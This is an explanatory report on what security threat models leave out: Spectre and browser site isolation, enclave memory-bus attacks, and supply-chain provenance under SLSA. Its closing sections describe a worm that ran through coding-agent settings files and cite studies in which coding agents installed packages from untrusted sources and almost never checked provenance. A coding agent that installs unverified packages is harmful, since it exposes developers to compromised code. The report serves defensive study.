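Browser makers first tried to deny attackers a precise clock. Most major browsers reduced timer precision to 20 microseconds or even 1 millisecond and added random variation. They also disabled SharedArrayBuffer, a feature that lets parts of a web application share memory, because a page could use it to build its own clock. Kocher and colleagues had already built a similar clock to get around Chrome's imprecise timer, in which one part of the page counted continuously while another read the count.

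Aleph Security (2018) reported in June that it had overcome the new limits, though the attack became much slower. Mcilroy and colleagues explained why a coarser clock slows the leak but does not stop it. On a 3 GHz processor, finding an item in the fastest cache rather than the next one might save 9 cycles, or 3 nanoseconds. A clock that ticks every 1,000 nanoseconds cannot show that difference, but the attacker can repeat the operation until the differences add up to one tick, which takes about 334 repetitions. By the same arithmetic, a 20-microsecond clock requires about 6,700 repetitions and a 1-millisecond clock about 333,000.

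The V8 developers also changed the code that their software generates. One method, masking, uses arithmetic to replace a forbidden position with a harmless one, so that even a wrong guess reads nothing secret. Mcilroy and colleagues proved that a general form of masking works for the bounds-check case in their mathematical model. They then measured what several defences cost on Octane, a standard test of JavaScript speed:

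| Defence | Slowdown on Octane |
|---|---|
| Stopping speculation at every branch | 2.8 times |
| Replacing indirect jumps, whose destination the processor has to predict | 1.52 times |
| Masking after safety checks in general | 19% |
| Masking only positions in lists | 10% |

None of these defences covered every variant. In Variant 4, the processor wrongly guesses that an earlier write to memory does not affect a later read, so it briefly uses an out-of-date value. The developers wrote that this variant "defeats everything we could think of". The defences were also easy to break. An engineer once added an optimisation to V8 that unintentionally removed some of them, presumably because masking looks redundant if the processor never guesses wrong.

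Mcilroy and colleagues built attacks that leaked more than 1 kilobyte per second from C++ programs and more than 10 bytes per second from JavaScript with a coarse timer. Even the slower rate would reveal a 32-byte encryption key in about three seconds, once the attacker had found it in memory. The researchers concluded that no known software defence could fully protect secrets from untrusted code in the same process.

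### Chromium's revised threat model

*Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think* states that Chromium's developers now assume active content, such as JavaScript, can read all the data in the process that runs it. Browsers should therefore keep one site's sensitive data out of any process that runs another site's code.

The same document adds a new exclusion to Chrome's threat model, covering possible attacks that read memory from other processes. The developers say that the hardware, its microcode and the operating system must maintain the boundary between processes, because an application can do nothing if they fail. This exclusion is better than the old tacit assumption because the developers name the boundary and the parties responsible for it, though Chrome's users still depend on those parties to maintain it.

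The developers also gave reasons for accepting some smaller risks. Chrome uses a single process to handle graphics from every site, and splitting it by site was not practical at the time. They did not believe an attacker could control speculation there well enough to steal data, and they invited evidence to the contrary through Chrome's bug reward programme. On Apple's phones, where Chrome had to use Apple's browser engine, they relied on Apple's defences.

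Shostack + Friends Blog's *Threat Model Thursday* highlighted a warning in the introduction that the problem extends well beyond browsers. It can affect any software that runs code from several sources in one address space and tries to keep that code separate. A program that opens documents containing scripts may need similar defences.

Such a document is harder to keep current than to write. The 27 April 2021 version describes browser features from 2020, but it still says that "as of May 2018" the developers expect to turn on site isolation soon, though Google had launched it by July 2018.

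### Site isolation and what it cost

Site isolation puts each website in its own process. Previously, a page embedded in another site's page typically ran in the same process, so a successful Spectre attack could read the embedded page's cookies or passwords (Google, 2018). Chrome now has to split a page that embeds other sites across several processes and assemble the parts on the screen. *Site Isolation* (Reis, Moshchuk and Oskov, 2019) describes an implementation of almost 450,000 lines of code. Chrome could ship it six months after Spectre was announced only because the work was already well advanced.

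The developers measured how site isolation affected memory use and loading times among Windows users for two weeks in October 2018, comparing equal-sized groups with and without it. At the median, the number of processes that display web pages rose from 4.4 to 6.2, but each was smaller, and Chrome's total memory use rose from 610 to 685 megabytes. Across light and heavy users, memory use rose by 9% to 13%, close to the threat model's estimate of about 10%. The time until a page showed its first content rose by no more than 2.25% overall. Going back or forward to a page slowed more, with the faster loads taking 28% longer, up from 177 to 227 milliseconds.

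In return, Chrome could restore its precise timers and remove the defences that had slowed JavaScript. The Chromium developers later planned to offer SharedArrayBuffer only to sites that accept stricter limits on the outside data they load.

The protection has gaps. Chrome treats all addresses under one registered domain as a single site, so a hostile page at one address may share a process with a sensitive page at another. Site isolation also does not protect images, video or scripts, which websites have always been able to load from one another. The extra memory use was a bigger problem on phones, and Chromium Blog's *Recent Site Isolation improvements* (2019) announced site isolation on Android only for sites where users enter passwords. Chrome's developers later asked website owners to help isolate their own data and described attacks like Spectre as "quite practical today" (Chromium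 Blog, 2021).

### New variants in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since tested the boundaries that Chromium's threat model leaves others to defend. grsecurity's *Cross-Process Spectre Exploitation* describes an attack from one process on another. In June 2025, *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* introduced two variants, Spectre-BSE and Spectre-BHS, which extract secrets from separate programs. Researchers at ETH Zurich attacked the boundary around virtual machines, which cloud companies use to run different customers' software on one computer. From a virtual machine with default settings, they read the host's memory at 32 bytes per second on an AMD Zen 4 processor, according to Kaspersky.

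In August 2026 two researchers at MIT published TONTOU, an attack on Intel and AMD processors. These processors have defences that clean up the branch predictor before sensitive code uses it, and *New type of attack can slip past the defenses* (Gordon, 2026) describes how the researchers exploited a split-second gap in this protection. They stole a Linux system's password file in 18 minutes. *18 минут и пароль root у хакеров* (Antipov, 2026) gives the leak rate as 5.47 bytes per second, which comes to about 5,900 bytes in that time. This is very slow compared with the 2018 demonstrations, but a password file is small. *Huit ans après Spectre, des chercheurs contournent encore eIBRS et Safe RET* (Bada, 2026) reports that AMD fixed the problem, while Intel preferred to pay a bounty.

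A month later the research group VUSec disclosed Branch Target Reuse. *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that the attack targets just-in-time compilers, which translate code into machine instructions while a program runs. Browsers, language runtimes and operating-system kernels all contain these compilers. *New Spectre Attack Leaks Linux Root Password Hash in Minutes* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the attack can leak the hash of a Linux administrator's password in minutes. A hash is a scrambled form of the password, so the attacker would still have to guess the original password.

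Newer architectures are also vulnerable to Spectre. Researchers at the CISPA Helmholtz Center and KU Leuven found that commercial chips based on RISC-V, an open architecture, were vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants. On one chip, they read Linux kernel memory at 338 bytes per second. Software defences written for other architectures do not transfer directly. According to SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026), the researchers think RISC-V "inherits mature threat models without accumulated hardening". Its designers had several years of Spectre research to draw on, so they can't use the original excuse that nobody had thought of the attack.

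These leak rates come from different chips and targets, so they don't show whether Spectre is getting easier or harder overall. The attacks have, however, forced repeated repairs to the boundary between processes, which Chromium left to the hardware and the operating system. Site isolation still helps by keeping other sites' data out of a web page's own process, which is easier for the page to read than another process because the attacker has more control over what it does.

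All of these figures come from researchers' demonstrations, and there is still little public evidence that criminals or governments have used Spectre against real victims. This lack of evidence is only weak evidence of safety, because a discarded instruction causes no error and leaves nothing in an ordinary log. But attackers also have better options than Spectre, which only reads memory, and does so slowly. A conventional browser bug may also let them change data or run programs. They have to find such a bug first, though, and the developer can then fix it. Speculation is much harder to remove because processors depend on it for so much of their speed.

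## Enclaves and attackers with physical access

After Spectre, Chromium's developers relied on the hardware and the operating system to keep processes separate. People who rent computers in the cloud may not want to trust the operating system, because the cloud company controls it. An enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a hardware-protected area meant to keep data secret even from the machine's operating system. Its users still have to trust the processor and the program inside the enclave.

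Intel's SGX (Software Guard Extensions) protects part of a single program, called an enclave. In a developer manual, Intel (2019) said that software outside an enclave could not read or write the enclave's memory, whatever its privileges. The processor works on unencrypted data inside the chip and encrypts whatever it sends to the separate memory modules. Two newer systems, Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP, protect a whole virtual machine, so customers can move existing software into one without dividing it into trusted and untrusted parts.

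### How a distant user checks an enclave

A dishonest operator could run a customer's program on an unprotected computer and claim that it was in an enclave. Remote attestation lets the customer check this claim. The processor computes a fingerprint of the code it loads into the enclave. The machine puts the fingerprint in a report, along with details of its hardware and security updates, and signs the report with a secret attestation key. The customer sends private data only if the signature is valid and the fingerprint matches that of the expected program.

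Customers can rely on the signature because the manufacturer vouches for the key. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms*, by the Intel engineers Johnson, Makaram and colleagues (2021), describes how Intel builds unique secrets into each processor and issues certificates for keys derived from them. Those keys then certify the attestation keys. Anyone who copies an attestation key out of a machine can sign a report about an unprotected computer, and the customer's check will still succeed.

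### Why AI services use enclaves

Schneier (2025) explained in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a cloud company can store data it cannot read, but normally needs to read the data to search it or train a model on it. A chatbot also normally needs readable data to answer a question. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but Forough, Kogias and Haddadi (2026), in *When Agents Handle Secrets*, put their overhead at two to four orders of magnitude, which makes them too slow for conversation with a large model.

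Large models run on GPUs, processors that do many calculations in parallel, so NVIDIA has extended the protected area to its GPUs' memory. NVIDIA reports that models run at up to 98% of their normal speed with the protection on. It sells the feature to companies that want to hide data from the host and to developers who want to hide a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. According to NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions*, the technology protects data "even from the host infrastructure provider" and will help expand Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the servers behind some of Apple's AI features.

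Forough and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of more than 600 IT leaders, in which 18% of organisations used enclave technology in production and 57% were testing it. They see a particular need for it in AI agents, which hold passwords and accumulate private information about their users. But an enclave does not stop prompt injection. Attestation identifies the program that is running but cannot show that the model will ignore hostile text.

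### The side-channel exclusion and Foreshadow

Intel stated in its manual that SGX was not designed to handle side-channel attacks, and left developers to protect their own enclaves. This might have worked if developers could have removed every side channel by rewriting their code, as they could with the timing leaks in AES.

In August 2018 researchers announced Foreshadow, an attack that used speculative execution to read enclave data from the processor's cache. They recovered attestation keys as well as ordinary secrets. The attack needed no flaw in the enclave's program, so even an enclave written exactly as Intel advised was vulnerable. Van Bulck et al. wrote that it "completely erodes trust" in unpatched SGX machines. Intel had made developers responsible for defending against side channels, but only Intel could fix this one, and it issued microcode updates.

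### What the manufacturers left out of physical protection

The first SGX processors, made for PCs, were fairly well protected against tampering with the memory. According to Intel's manual, someone who tapped the memory would see only encrypted data. The processor also kept a tree of check values and counters to detect whether someone had changed the data or put back an old copy.

This tree was expensive to extend. Johnson and colleagues explain that each extra level protects eight times as much memory, but the processor has to fetch more check values whenever it uses that memory. Moving from 512 megabytes to 1 terabyte, an increase of 2,048 times, would take about four more levels. Intel left the tree out of its server processors and accepted weaker protection in return for speed. The company's own ratings show the difference, including those in a technical paper that Intel (2026) revised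 in April:

| Protection against a physical attacker | SGX on PCs | SGX on servers (2021 paper) | SGX and TDX on servers (2026 paper) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading data | Yes | Yes, with a condition | Partial |
| Changing data | Yes | No | No, or partial in a stricter mode |
| Putting back an old copy | Yes | No | No |

The 2021 paper gave the condition in a note below the table. The encryption would keep data secret only from an attacker who saw the encrypted data once, not from one who observed it as the system changed it. It would therefore protect a stolen memory module, but not necessarily a running server that someone was monitoring.

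AMD (2020) made a similar distinction in its white paper on SEV-SNP. It said the system could block attacks that analyse memory chips offline, but it excluded integrity attacks on the memory connection of a running machine, which it called "very complex" and said needed a lot of local access and resources. AMD also left it to developers of the software inside the virtual machine to defend against most side channels.

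NVIDIA's first white paper about confidential computing on the H100, one of its AI processors, has a section on out-of-scope threats. In a blog post about the same processor, NVIDIA lists physical attacks among the risks to virtual machines and then presents confidential computing as a solution. The system is hard to check independently because only one component is open source, and *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes the published information as "fragmented and incomplete". The GPU's protection also depends on a confidential virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor, so the exclusions in that company's threat model apply to NVIDIA's customers too.

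### Three attacks on the memory bus

The memory bus connects a processor to its memory. An attacker can place a small circuit board, called an interposer, between a memory module and its socket to observe or alter the signals. *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus* (Lee, Jung and colleagues, 2020) describes using this approach to learn which memory addresses an enclave accessed, since the processor does not encrypt addresses. Such a setup reportedly cost about $170,000.

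Researchers announced three much cheaper attacks in September and October 2025:

| Attack | Equipment cost | Memory type | Systems affected | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Under €50 | DDR4 | SGX, SEV-SNP | Access to protected memory |
| WireTap | About $1,000 | DDR4 | SGX | Attestation keys |
| TEE.fail | Under $1,000 | DDR5, used in newer servers | SGX, TDX, SEV-SNP | Intel attestation keys, and signing keys from an AMD virtual machine |

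WireTap and TEE.fail exploit the way these processors encrypt memory. In simplified form:

encrypted data = *E*(key, address, data)

The formula has no counter or random value, so writing the same data to the same address always produces the same encrypted data until the encryption key changes. An observer cannot decrypt the data directly but can recognise repetitions and gradually build a dictionary that matches encrypted values to known data. Cryptographic software often reuses a small set of values in an order that depends on a secret key, so the repetitions can reveal that secret key. The Hacker News (2025) reports that WireTap works even against constant-time code, which programmers adopted in response to the attacks on AES and TLS. The running time of such code does not reveal the secret, but the code still writes recognisable values to memory.

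Battering RAM redirects memory accesses instead. Johnson and colleagues had recognised that an attacker could reach protected data if two addresses led to the same place in memory, so Intel's firmware checks for this when the machine starts. In 2024 an earlier attack, BadRAM, created such duplicate addresses by making a memory module appear larger than it was. AMD's *Undermining Integrity Features of SEV-SNP with Memory Aliasing* rated the problem medium severity, and both companies issued fixes. Battering RAM's interposer behaves normally during the startup check and begins redirecting accesses later. The check relied on an unstated assumption that the memory layout would not change after startup.

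All three attacks need access to the server's motherboard, and TEE.fail also needs control of the operating system. An outside hacker would struggle to get both, but a cloud operator already has them. KU Leuven, which developed Battering RAM with the University of Birmingham, said the attack could come through data-centre maintenance staff or government surveillance and would leave no trace. The Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research.

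### What a stolen attestation key allows

TEE.fail showed that an attacker with an attestation key from one Intel server can forge reports for any other computer. The attacker can therefore take the key from a server they own, without opening the machine that a customer thinks they are using.

In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues used this to defeat NVIDIA's GPU attestation without extracting a key from the GPU. They presented a genuine attestation from a GPU in a different computer as their own, and the forged Intel TDX report made the combination look valid. They could then run a chatbot interface and a tool for programming notebooks without hardware protection, while both still passed NVIDIA's check. A dishonest host could read a user's conversations this way, or return false answers.

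The researchers also attacked blockchain services, some of which let anyone add a machine to the network if it passes attestation. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum system, handles millions of dollars a month. The researchers showed how a malicious operator could extract its secrets and trade ahead of its users without detection. Secret Network stored a single master key in the enclaves of all its validators, the machines that run the network. With a private key extracted from one validator's enclave, the researchers could get the master key and read all of the network's confidential data.

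### Whether the exclusion was reasonable

Neither Intel nor AMD changed its scope in response. Intel's advisory *TEE.fail* (2025) left the company's earlier out-of-scope statement in place. In *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* (2025) and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD said it planned no mitigations for Battering RAM or TEE.fail. Both advisories refer to the threat table in AMD's 2020 white paper. The table lists offline memory analysis and active corruption of memory, but TEE.fail passively reads a running machine's memory traffic, so AMD's exclusion was less explicit than its reply suggested.

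The companies have a good case for excluding physical attacks. Enclaves can still protect customers from a hacker who takes over the cloud company's software remotely. One reader of Schneier's blog argued that a processor can hardly protect a whole computer against every physical threat, and that doing so would require the tamper-resistant casing found on specialised security devices. A bank that runs enclaves in its own guarded data centre may lose little from the exclusion.

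But the main selling point of enclaves is that customers can use machines in buildings they do not control. Schneier called physical access "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". Intel encouraged that expectation. Johnson and colleagues wrote that cloud operators wanted to tell customers "you don't have to trust us", in the same paper that described removing some of the protection against those operators. Intel's white paper on TDX said that customers could exclude the cloud platform's operators, including the people who can open the server, from their trusted computing base.

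The two companies' exclusions also had different weaknesses. Intel's 2021 note correctly described what its encryption could not do, as WireTap and TEE.fail confirmed. AMD relied on an estimate of how much effort an attack would take, as the designers of TLS 1.2 had done with their small timing leak. AMD's estimate later proved too high. Chuang and colleagues built their interposer with tweezers, a simple soldering iron and second-hand parts, and used outdated analysis equipment that had become cheap.

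Intel's exclusion was public, but customers could easily have missed it. The crucial condition was in a note to a table in an engineering paper, while on the page where developers downloaded its SGX software, Intel said it had designed SGX to protect against "hardware and software attacks". Companies that built on the chips sometimes promised more. Fortanix (2020), which sells security software based on SGX, told customers that attackers could not compromise their data "even by physically probing the memory bus". This was close to what Intel wrote in its manual about PC processors at the time, but customers could no longer safely rely on it once Intel had moved SGX to servers with weaker memory protection.

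It is hard to tell how many people were misled. Chuang and colleagues found that services often acknowledged enclaves' poor security record but argued that attacks needed a laboratory and expensive equipment. Their developers seem to have known about the risk but underestimated it. Users were less able to judge it, because they would have had to trace the service's promise back to the chip maker's documents.

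### What changed afterwards

Intel told the researchers that an update could not repair the memory encryption in existing processors. Intel's 2026 paper states the limits more clearly than the 2021 paper, and suggests that developers mix changing random values into sensitive data before writing it to memory. This makes a dictionary less useful but takes more storage, and developers have to identify which data needs it.

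AMD has since been more flexible about a different attack. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (August 2026) described a way for someone with physical access to run their own code on the security processor that SEV-SNP depends on. AMD said the attack was outside its threat model but provided fixes anyway as an extra layer of defence. This was probably an easier decision because AMD could fix the problem in firmware, whereas stronger memory encryption would need new hardware.

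Among services, blockchain projects made the clearest changes. Chuang and colleagues report that several are adding checks that a machine is in a trusted cloud data centre, or accepting only specific processors known to be in secure places. These measures would block an attacker who takes a key from a server at home and uses it to join the network. They also require users to trust the data centre's staff again, which many of these services had adopted enclaves to avoid.

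## Software supply chains: what signed provenance does not cover

A customer can learn from an enclave's attestation which program is running, but not whether its developers built it from trustworthy code. Most programs include packages of code that other people wrote and published for reuse. A program's supply chain is all the people, code and machines that help produce it. Users can rarely inspect all of this, so they rely on signatures and other records of where the software came from.

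In 2020, investigators found that attackers had broken into SolarWinds, which makes network-management software, and compromised the system that built its products from source code. Their implant added malicious code during each build, and SolarWinds then signed the result and sent it to customers as an ordinary update. The signature correctly identified SolarWinds as the source of the update, but customers took that to mean the update was safe.

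In 2024, a contributor added a backdoor to XZ Utils, compression software found on most Linux systems, without having to break in. The contributor had gradually earned the trust of the project's maintainer and gained the right to publish releases, then used that right to add the backdoor. After SolarWinds, in which a signed update was malicious, the XZ Utils attack showed that a trusted maintainer can be malicious too.

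### What a provenance attestation proves

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is an industry specification for protecting software between its source code and its users. It cites the SolarWinds attack as one reason it was created. Its central tool is the provenance attestation, a signed record of where and how a package was built. The service that runs the build, called the build platform, produces this record. The record includes a hash of the package, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the package.

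Someone installing a package can use the attestation to check four things:

- The signature comes from a build platform they trust.
- The hash matches the package they received.
- The source code came from the repository they expected.
- The platform followed the expected build instructions and settings.

Suppose an attacker copies an open-source project, adds malicious code and builds it on the same platform as the real project. The attestation has a genuine signature and the right hash, but it records the attacker's copy as the source. Users will reject the package if they compare that source with the real project's address, but not if they only check for a valid signature.

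SLSA has three build levels:

| Build level | Main requirement | Example of an attack it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The package has provenance | Someone alters a package after the build, so the hash no longer matches |
| 2 | A hosted platform creates and signs the provenance | Someone edits the provenance to hide an improper build |
| 3 | The platform isolates builds from each other and from its signing secrets | One build tampers with another, or steals the signing key |

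A SLSA level describes the build platform, and a valid signature does not prove that the platform meets that level. Someone has to examine the platform beforehand and decide the highest level at which its signatures can be trusted. Users must still trust some platforms under SLSA, which aims to keep their number small enough for experts to examine each one carefully.

### What version 1.0 left out, and how the list changed

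SLSA's *Threats & mitigations* sets out the threat model for version 1.0, which came out in 2023. It covers attacks at each stage from writing code to installing a package, and it has three important exclusions:

- **Changes to source code.** Version 1.0 had no defence against someone who submitted malicious code to the official repository or broke into it. The maintainers expected a later version to cover this.
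- **Compromised dependencies.** A dependency is a package that other software needs. If an attacker adds malicious code to one, software that uses it may become malicious too, even though its own provenance is accurate. Version 1.0 advised users to check the provenance of each dependency separately where they could.
- **Typosquatting.** An attacker registers a name that resembles a popular package's and waits for people to mistype it. Provenance is little help here, because it accurately describes the package that the user requested by mistake.

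Under this list, the SolarWinds attack was in scope and the XZ attack was not. The exclusions were reasonable for a system that records builds, since an accurate record of a build cannot show whether the code was malicious. But "out of scope" covered both threats that the maintainers hoped to address later and threats that SLSA might never be able to stop.

SLSA's maintainers noticed this problem. In a draft of version 1.1 of *Threats & mitigations*, they left a note to revisit "any item that says 'out of scope'", because they wanted to expand the project to cover all of these threats. They suggested saying, more precisely, that the current version had no specific defence but the threat was in scope for the project overall. In another note, they wondered whether the XZ attack, whose perpetrator started as an outside contributor and became a maintainer, belonged among threats from a software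 producer. They had separated malicious producers from people who submit malicious changes, but admitted that the difference was "still a bit fuzzy".

Most of these entries became "not currently addressed" in the final text of version 1.1. SLSA also explained that none of its controls can directly stop a producer that sets out to harm its own users, so users need other reasons to trust the producer, such as a large community reading the code or the producer's legal and reputational incentives. The maintainers also added a defence against dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a public package with the same name as a company's internal one. The company can reject the attacker's package if it builds its own on a Level 2 platform and checks the provenance at installation. Version 1.1 still did not address typosquatting.

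Version 1.2 added a source track, a separate set of levels for how a project manages changes to its code. The system that stores the code can record who made a change and whether the project's rules, such as mandatory review, were in force. Users can then reject a package whose source lacks that evidence. This might have made the XZ attack harder, but only if the project had required approval from a second trusted person, which small projects often don't have, and that person had spotted the backdoor.

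Even version 1.2 leaves out code quality and malicious producers. It also has no single level for a package together with all its dependencies.

### The TanStack compromise

TanStack is a family of open-source tools for building web applications. Its developers publish them on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, and build them with GitHub Actions, a service that runs a project's automated tasks, or workflows. OSV's security advisory *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026) reports that on 11 May 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes.

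When a developer installed one of these versions, it collected passwords and keys for cloud services, GitHub and other systems. It was also a worm, a program that spreads by itself. It looked for packages the developer maintained, then published infected versions of them. The worm reached more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral.

The attacker did not need a maintainer's password or permission to change TanStack's code, because three assumptions failed in sequence.

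TanStack's developers assumed that a stranger's proposed change could not harm the project before a maintainer accepted it. Anyone can propose a change to a public project, and workflows often test it before a person reviews it. This is safe if the test has no access to anything valuable. But one TanStack workflow ran strangers' code with the project's permissions, so the attacker only had to propose a change.

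The release workflow also relied on files that earlier workflows had saved. GitHub Actions keeps downloaded packages in a shared cache to save time, and it let the test workflow write to the cache that the release workflow later read. The attacker's code left altered files there, and the next time TanStack ran its release workflow, it loaded the attacker's code from them.

The last assumption was that only the official publishing step would use the project's identity. TanStack used trusted publishing, in which a workflow gets a short-lived token from GitHub and npm accepts it in place of a permanent password. This is normally safer because there is no password to steal. However, the attacker's code was already running inside the release workflow, so it could take the token and publish to npm itself. Both workflow runs failed, and TanStack's own tests had detected a problem, but the malicious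 packages were already public.

Security researchers knew about all three weaknesses. OSV cites May 2024 research on the shared cache and notes that the attacker took the token using a method from a March 2025 attack. According to heise online's *After cyberattacks*, TanStack admitted it had been too careless, since GitHub had warned for years about the kind of workflow that let the attacker in.

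The theft of credentials affected other companies, including Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software and faced a ransom incident. Grafana reported in its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026) that the incident was limited to its GitHub environment and that nobody had gained unauthorised access to customers' production systems. CIRCL's vulnerability record, *CVE-2026-45321 (GCVE-0-2026-45321)*, also lists known use in ransomware campaigns.

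### Level 2 or Level 3?

SLSA's maintainers said that the malicious packages' attestations had valid signatures but that the build platform met only Build Level 2. They were responding to several reports of "valid SLSA Build Level 3 attestations", which would have meant that the attacker had defeated SLSA's highest build level. The attestations correctly recorded TanStack's repository, its release workflow and GitHub's standard build machines. But Level 3 requires that one build cannot poison another's cache and that no build can reach the platform's signing secrets, and this platform met neither requirement.

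The maintainers are right about the level, because the threat model for version 1.0 had listed cache poisoning and the theft of signing secrets before the attack as threats that a Level 3 platform must prevent. The reports seem to have inferred the level from the attestation, but it depended on the platform.

This correction would not have helped most TanStack users, though, because the malicious packages' attestations were indistinguishable from those on TanStack's legitimate releases. A user who checked for the expected platform, repository and workflow would have accepted the malicious packages, and requiring Level 3 would have meant rejecting the legitimate releases too.

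A developer's choice of build platform affects whom users must trust to keep attackers out of the build. At SLSA Build Level 2, users depend on each project's developers for this, while at Level 3 they depend on the platform. GitHub's route to Level 3 requires developers to use a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so users must also trust whoever controls that workflow.

The steps in the attack compare with SLSA's scope as follows:

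| What happened | Assumption that failed | Status under SLSA |
|---|---|---|
| A stranger's code ran with the project's permissions | Proposed changes are harmless until a maintainer accepts them | Out of scope, because SLSA does not assess how developers configure their workflows |
| The release workflow loaded altered files | Files in the shared cache are trustworthy | In scope at Level 3, but not implemented |
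| The attacker used the project's identity to publish | Only the official publishing step can use that identity | In scope at Level 3, but not implemented |
| Other developers installed the packages | A package from the expected source is safe | Out of scope in version 1.0, as a compromised dependency |

Each of these steps was out of scope or lacked a working defence. Level 2 stops an impostor who publishes from a different repository, but this attacker could use the real one.

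In the earlier cases, AES and TLS 1.2, the designers misjudged a threat and left it out of their threat model. SLSA's designers correctly judged two of the threats in this attack and specified a defence, but the build platform did not provide it. Someone who reviewed only SLSA's exclusions would have missed both threats.

GitHub has since closed much of the gap. In June 2026 it changed its standard tool for fetching code so that, by default, the tool no longer fetches strangers' code in the workflows attackers most often exploit. It also stopped less trusted workflows from changing the shared cache. In May npm introduced staged publishing, which requires a maintainer to approve each release with a second form of authentication. This would make a stolen publishing token much less useful, but projects have to opt in.

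SLSA's maintainers suggest two further measures. A registry or project could raise an alarm when a failed workflow publishes a package, which would have exposed the TanStack attack within minutes. An independent organisation could also rebuild packages from the official source on its own machines. TanStack's official source was clean, so the rebuilt packages would not have matched the malicious ones.

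### A worm that used agents' settings

In August another worm reached developers who had not installed anything. Datadog Security Labs' *'ChainDrop' worm compromises hundreds of popular npm packages* (2026) traces it to malicious changes in the repository of the popular npm package keyv. The changes included settings files for Claude Code and the code editor Visual Studio Code. These settings made the malware run when a developer opened the project's folder in the editor or started a Claude session there.

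Both programs let a project specify commands to run automatically at the start of a session, which is useful for routine setup. The attack exploited the assumption that opening a project to look at it is safe. The software around the language model ran the command without the model having to read or obey any hostile text, so this was not prompt injection, and training the model to resist hostile instructions would not have helped. Checking the provenance of packages would not have helped either, because the developer had only copied the source code.

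This also made the victims harder to find. The SANS Internet Storm Center, which monitors attacks, pointed out that most teams look for people who installed an infected package, so they would miss anyone who had only opened the project.

Estimates of the worm's reach differ because it was still spreading. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) counted more than 1,300 infected package versions by 6 August, while SANS Internet Storm Center counted more than 2,000 versions of over 440 packages. The Singapore agency put the packages' combined downloads at 2 billion a month, a measure of their popularity. Far fewer people would have installed an infected version.

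The infected version of keyv also had genuine provenance. The first malicious change that Datadog recovered dates from 09:02 UTC on 4 August. At 09:08, a GitHub comment warned against publishing the code until someone had investigated. The official workflow still published the package at 09:35, with an attestation that correctly linked it to the malicious source code. Datadog says that npm provenance in such cases is real but does not show that a package is safe.

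With keyv, the malicious code was in the official source, so even a perfect build platform would have reproduced it. TanStack's source code was clean, and the attacker interfered with the build, which a Level 3 platform could have prevented. SLSA's source track is more relevant to keyv. The malicious code entered the project's main branch without a recorded merge of a proposed change, so a user who required evidence of review would have had a reason to reject the release.

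Provenance would have been more useful when the worm spread with stolen npm tokens, because it published those infected packages directly, without provenance. A user who required provenance for packages that normally have it would have rejected those versions.

### Whether coding agents check what they install

Signed provenance only helps if whoever installs the package checks it. Coding agents increasingly do the installing, reading a project's instructions and running the commands themselves. People rarely verify packages either, but they may notice an odd name or an unfamiliar address before running the command.

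In *Setup Complete, Now You Are Compromised*, Bagmar and Saraf (2026) tested whether agents notice when a project's setup files direct them to a misspelled package, an untrusted source or a version with known flaws. They wrote ordinary-looking projects with such files and asked agents to set them up, without mentioning security. The experiment covered twelve scenarios and nine combinations of a model with a harness, the software that gives the model its tools and runs its commands.

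The agents reliably caught obvious misspellings but sometimes missed more plausible names. Almost all of them installed packages from untrusted sources. Detection depended on the harness as well as the model. In one test, changing only the harness reduced detection from 10 out of 10 runs to 9 out of 30. With a different untrusted address, changing the harness raised detection from 0 out of 10 to 10 out of 10. A company therefore cannot assume that a model that was safe in one product will be safe in another.

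Agents are fairly good at spotting misspelled names, which SLSA does not address, but bad at spotting untrusted sources, which provenance can reveal. An agent that checked provenance could catch both.

Shan (2026), in *Do AI Coding Assistants Check Before They Install?*, tested whether coding assistants check a project's provenance before installing it when the information is available. The study used nine copies of each of six real projects, three from supercomputing and three from quantum computing. One copy was unchanged. Four copies each added one item: a signed release, a provenance attestation, a list of software components or a statement of the project's official channels. Another copy had all four items, two had a signature or attestation from the wrong party, and one had project descriptions that contradicted each other.

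In the main study, three models tried to install the copies using two harnesses, only one of which asked for approval before each command. Shan preregistered the plan and scored the assistants from logs of their actions rather than from their own accounts. In nine of the 1,920 trials, an assistant opened one of the added records before deciding whether to install. No assistant ran a command to verify a record.

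| Model | Trials | Opened a record before deciding | Verified a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 14B, run locally | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 360 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 360 | 9 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 (extra test) | 72 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 (extra test) | 72 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 (extra test) | 50 | 0 | 0 |

More expensive models did no better. Claude Fable 5 cost about $1.00 per trial, ten times as much as Claude Sonnet 5, and opened nothing. Asking for approval did not help either. Three of the nine cases occurred in the harness that asked, and six occurred in the one that did not. However, a script approved every request, so this does not show what would happen if a person reviewed the requests and refused some.

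The small local model lowers the overall rate to 0.5%. It accounts for nearly two thirds of the main trials and usually finished in two steps without exploring the project. Without it, the rate is 9 in 720, or 1.25%. Shan's comparison with the unchanged copies adds little, because those copies had no added record for an assistant to open.

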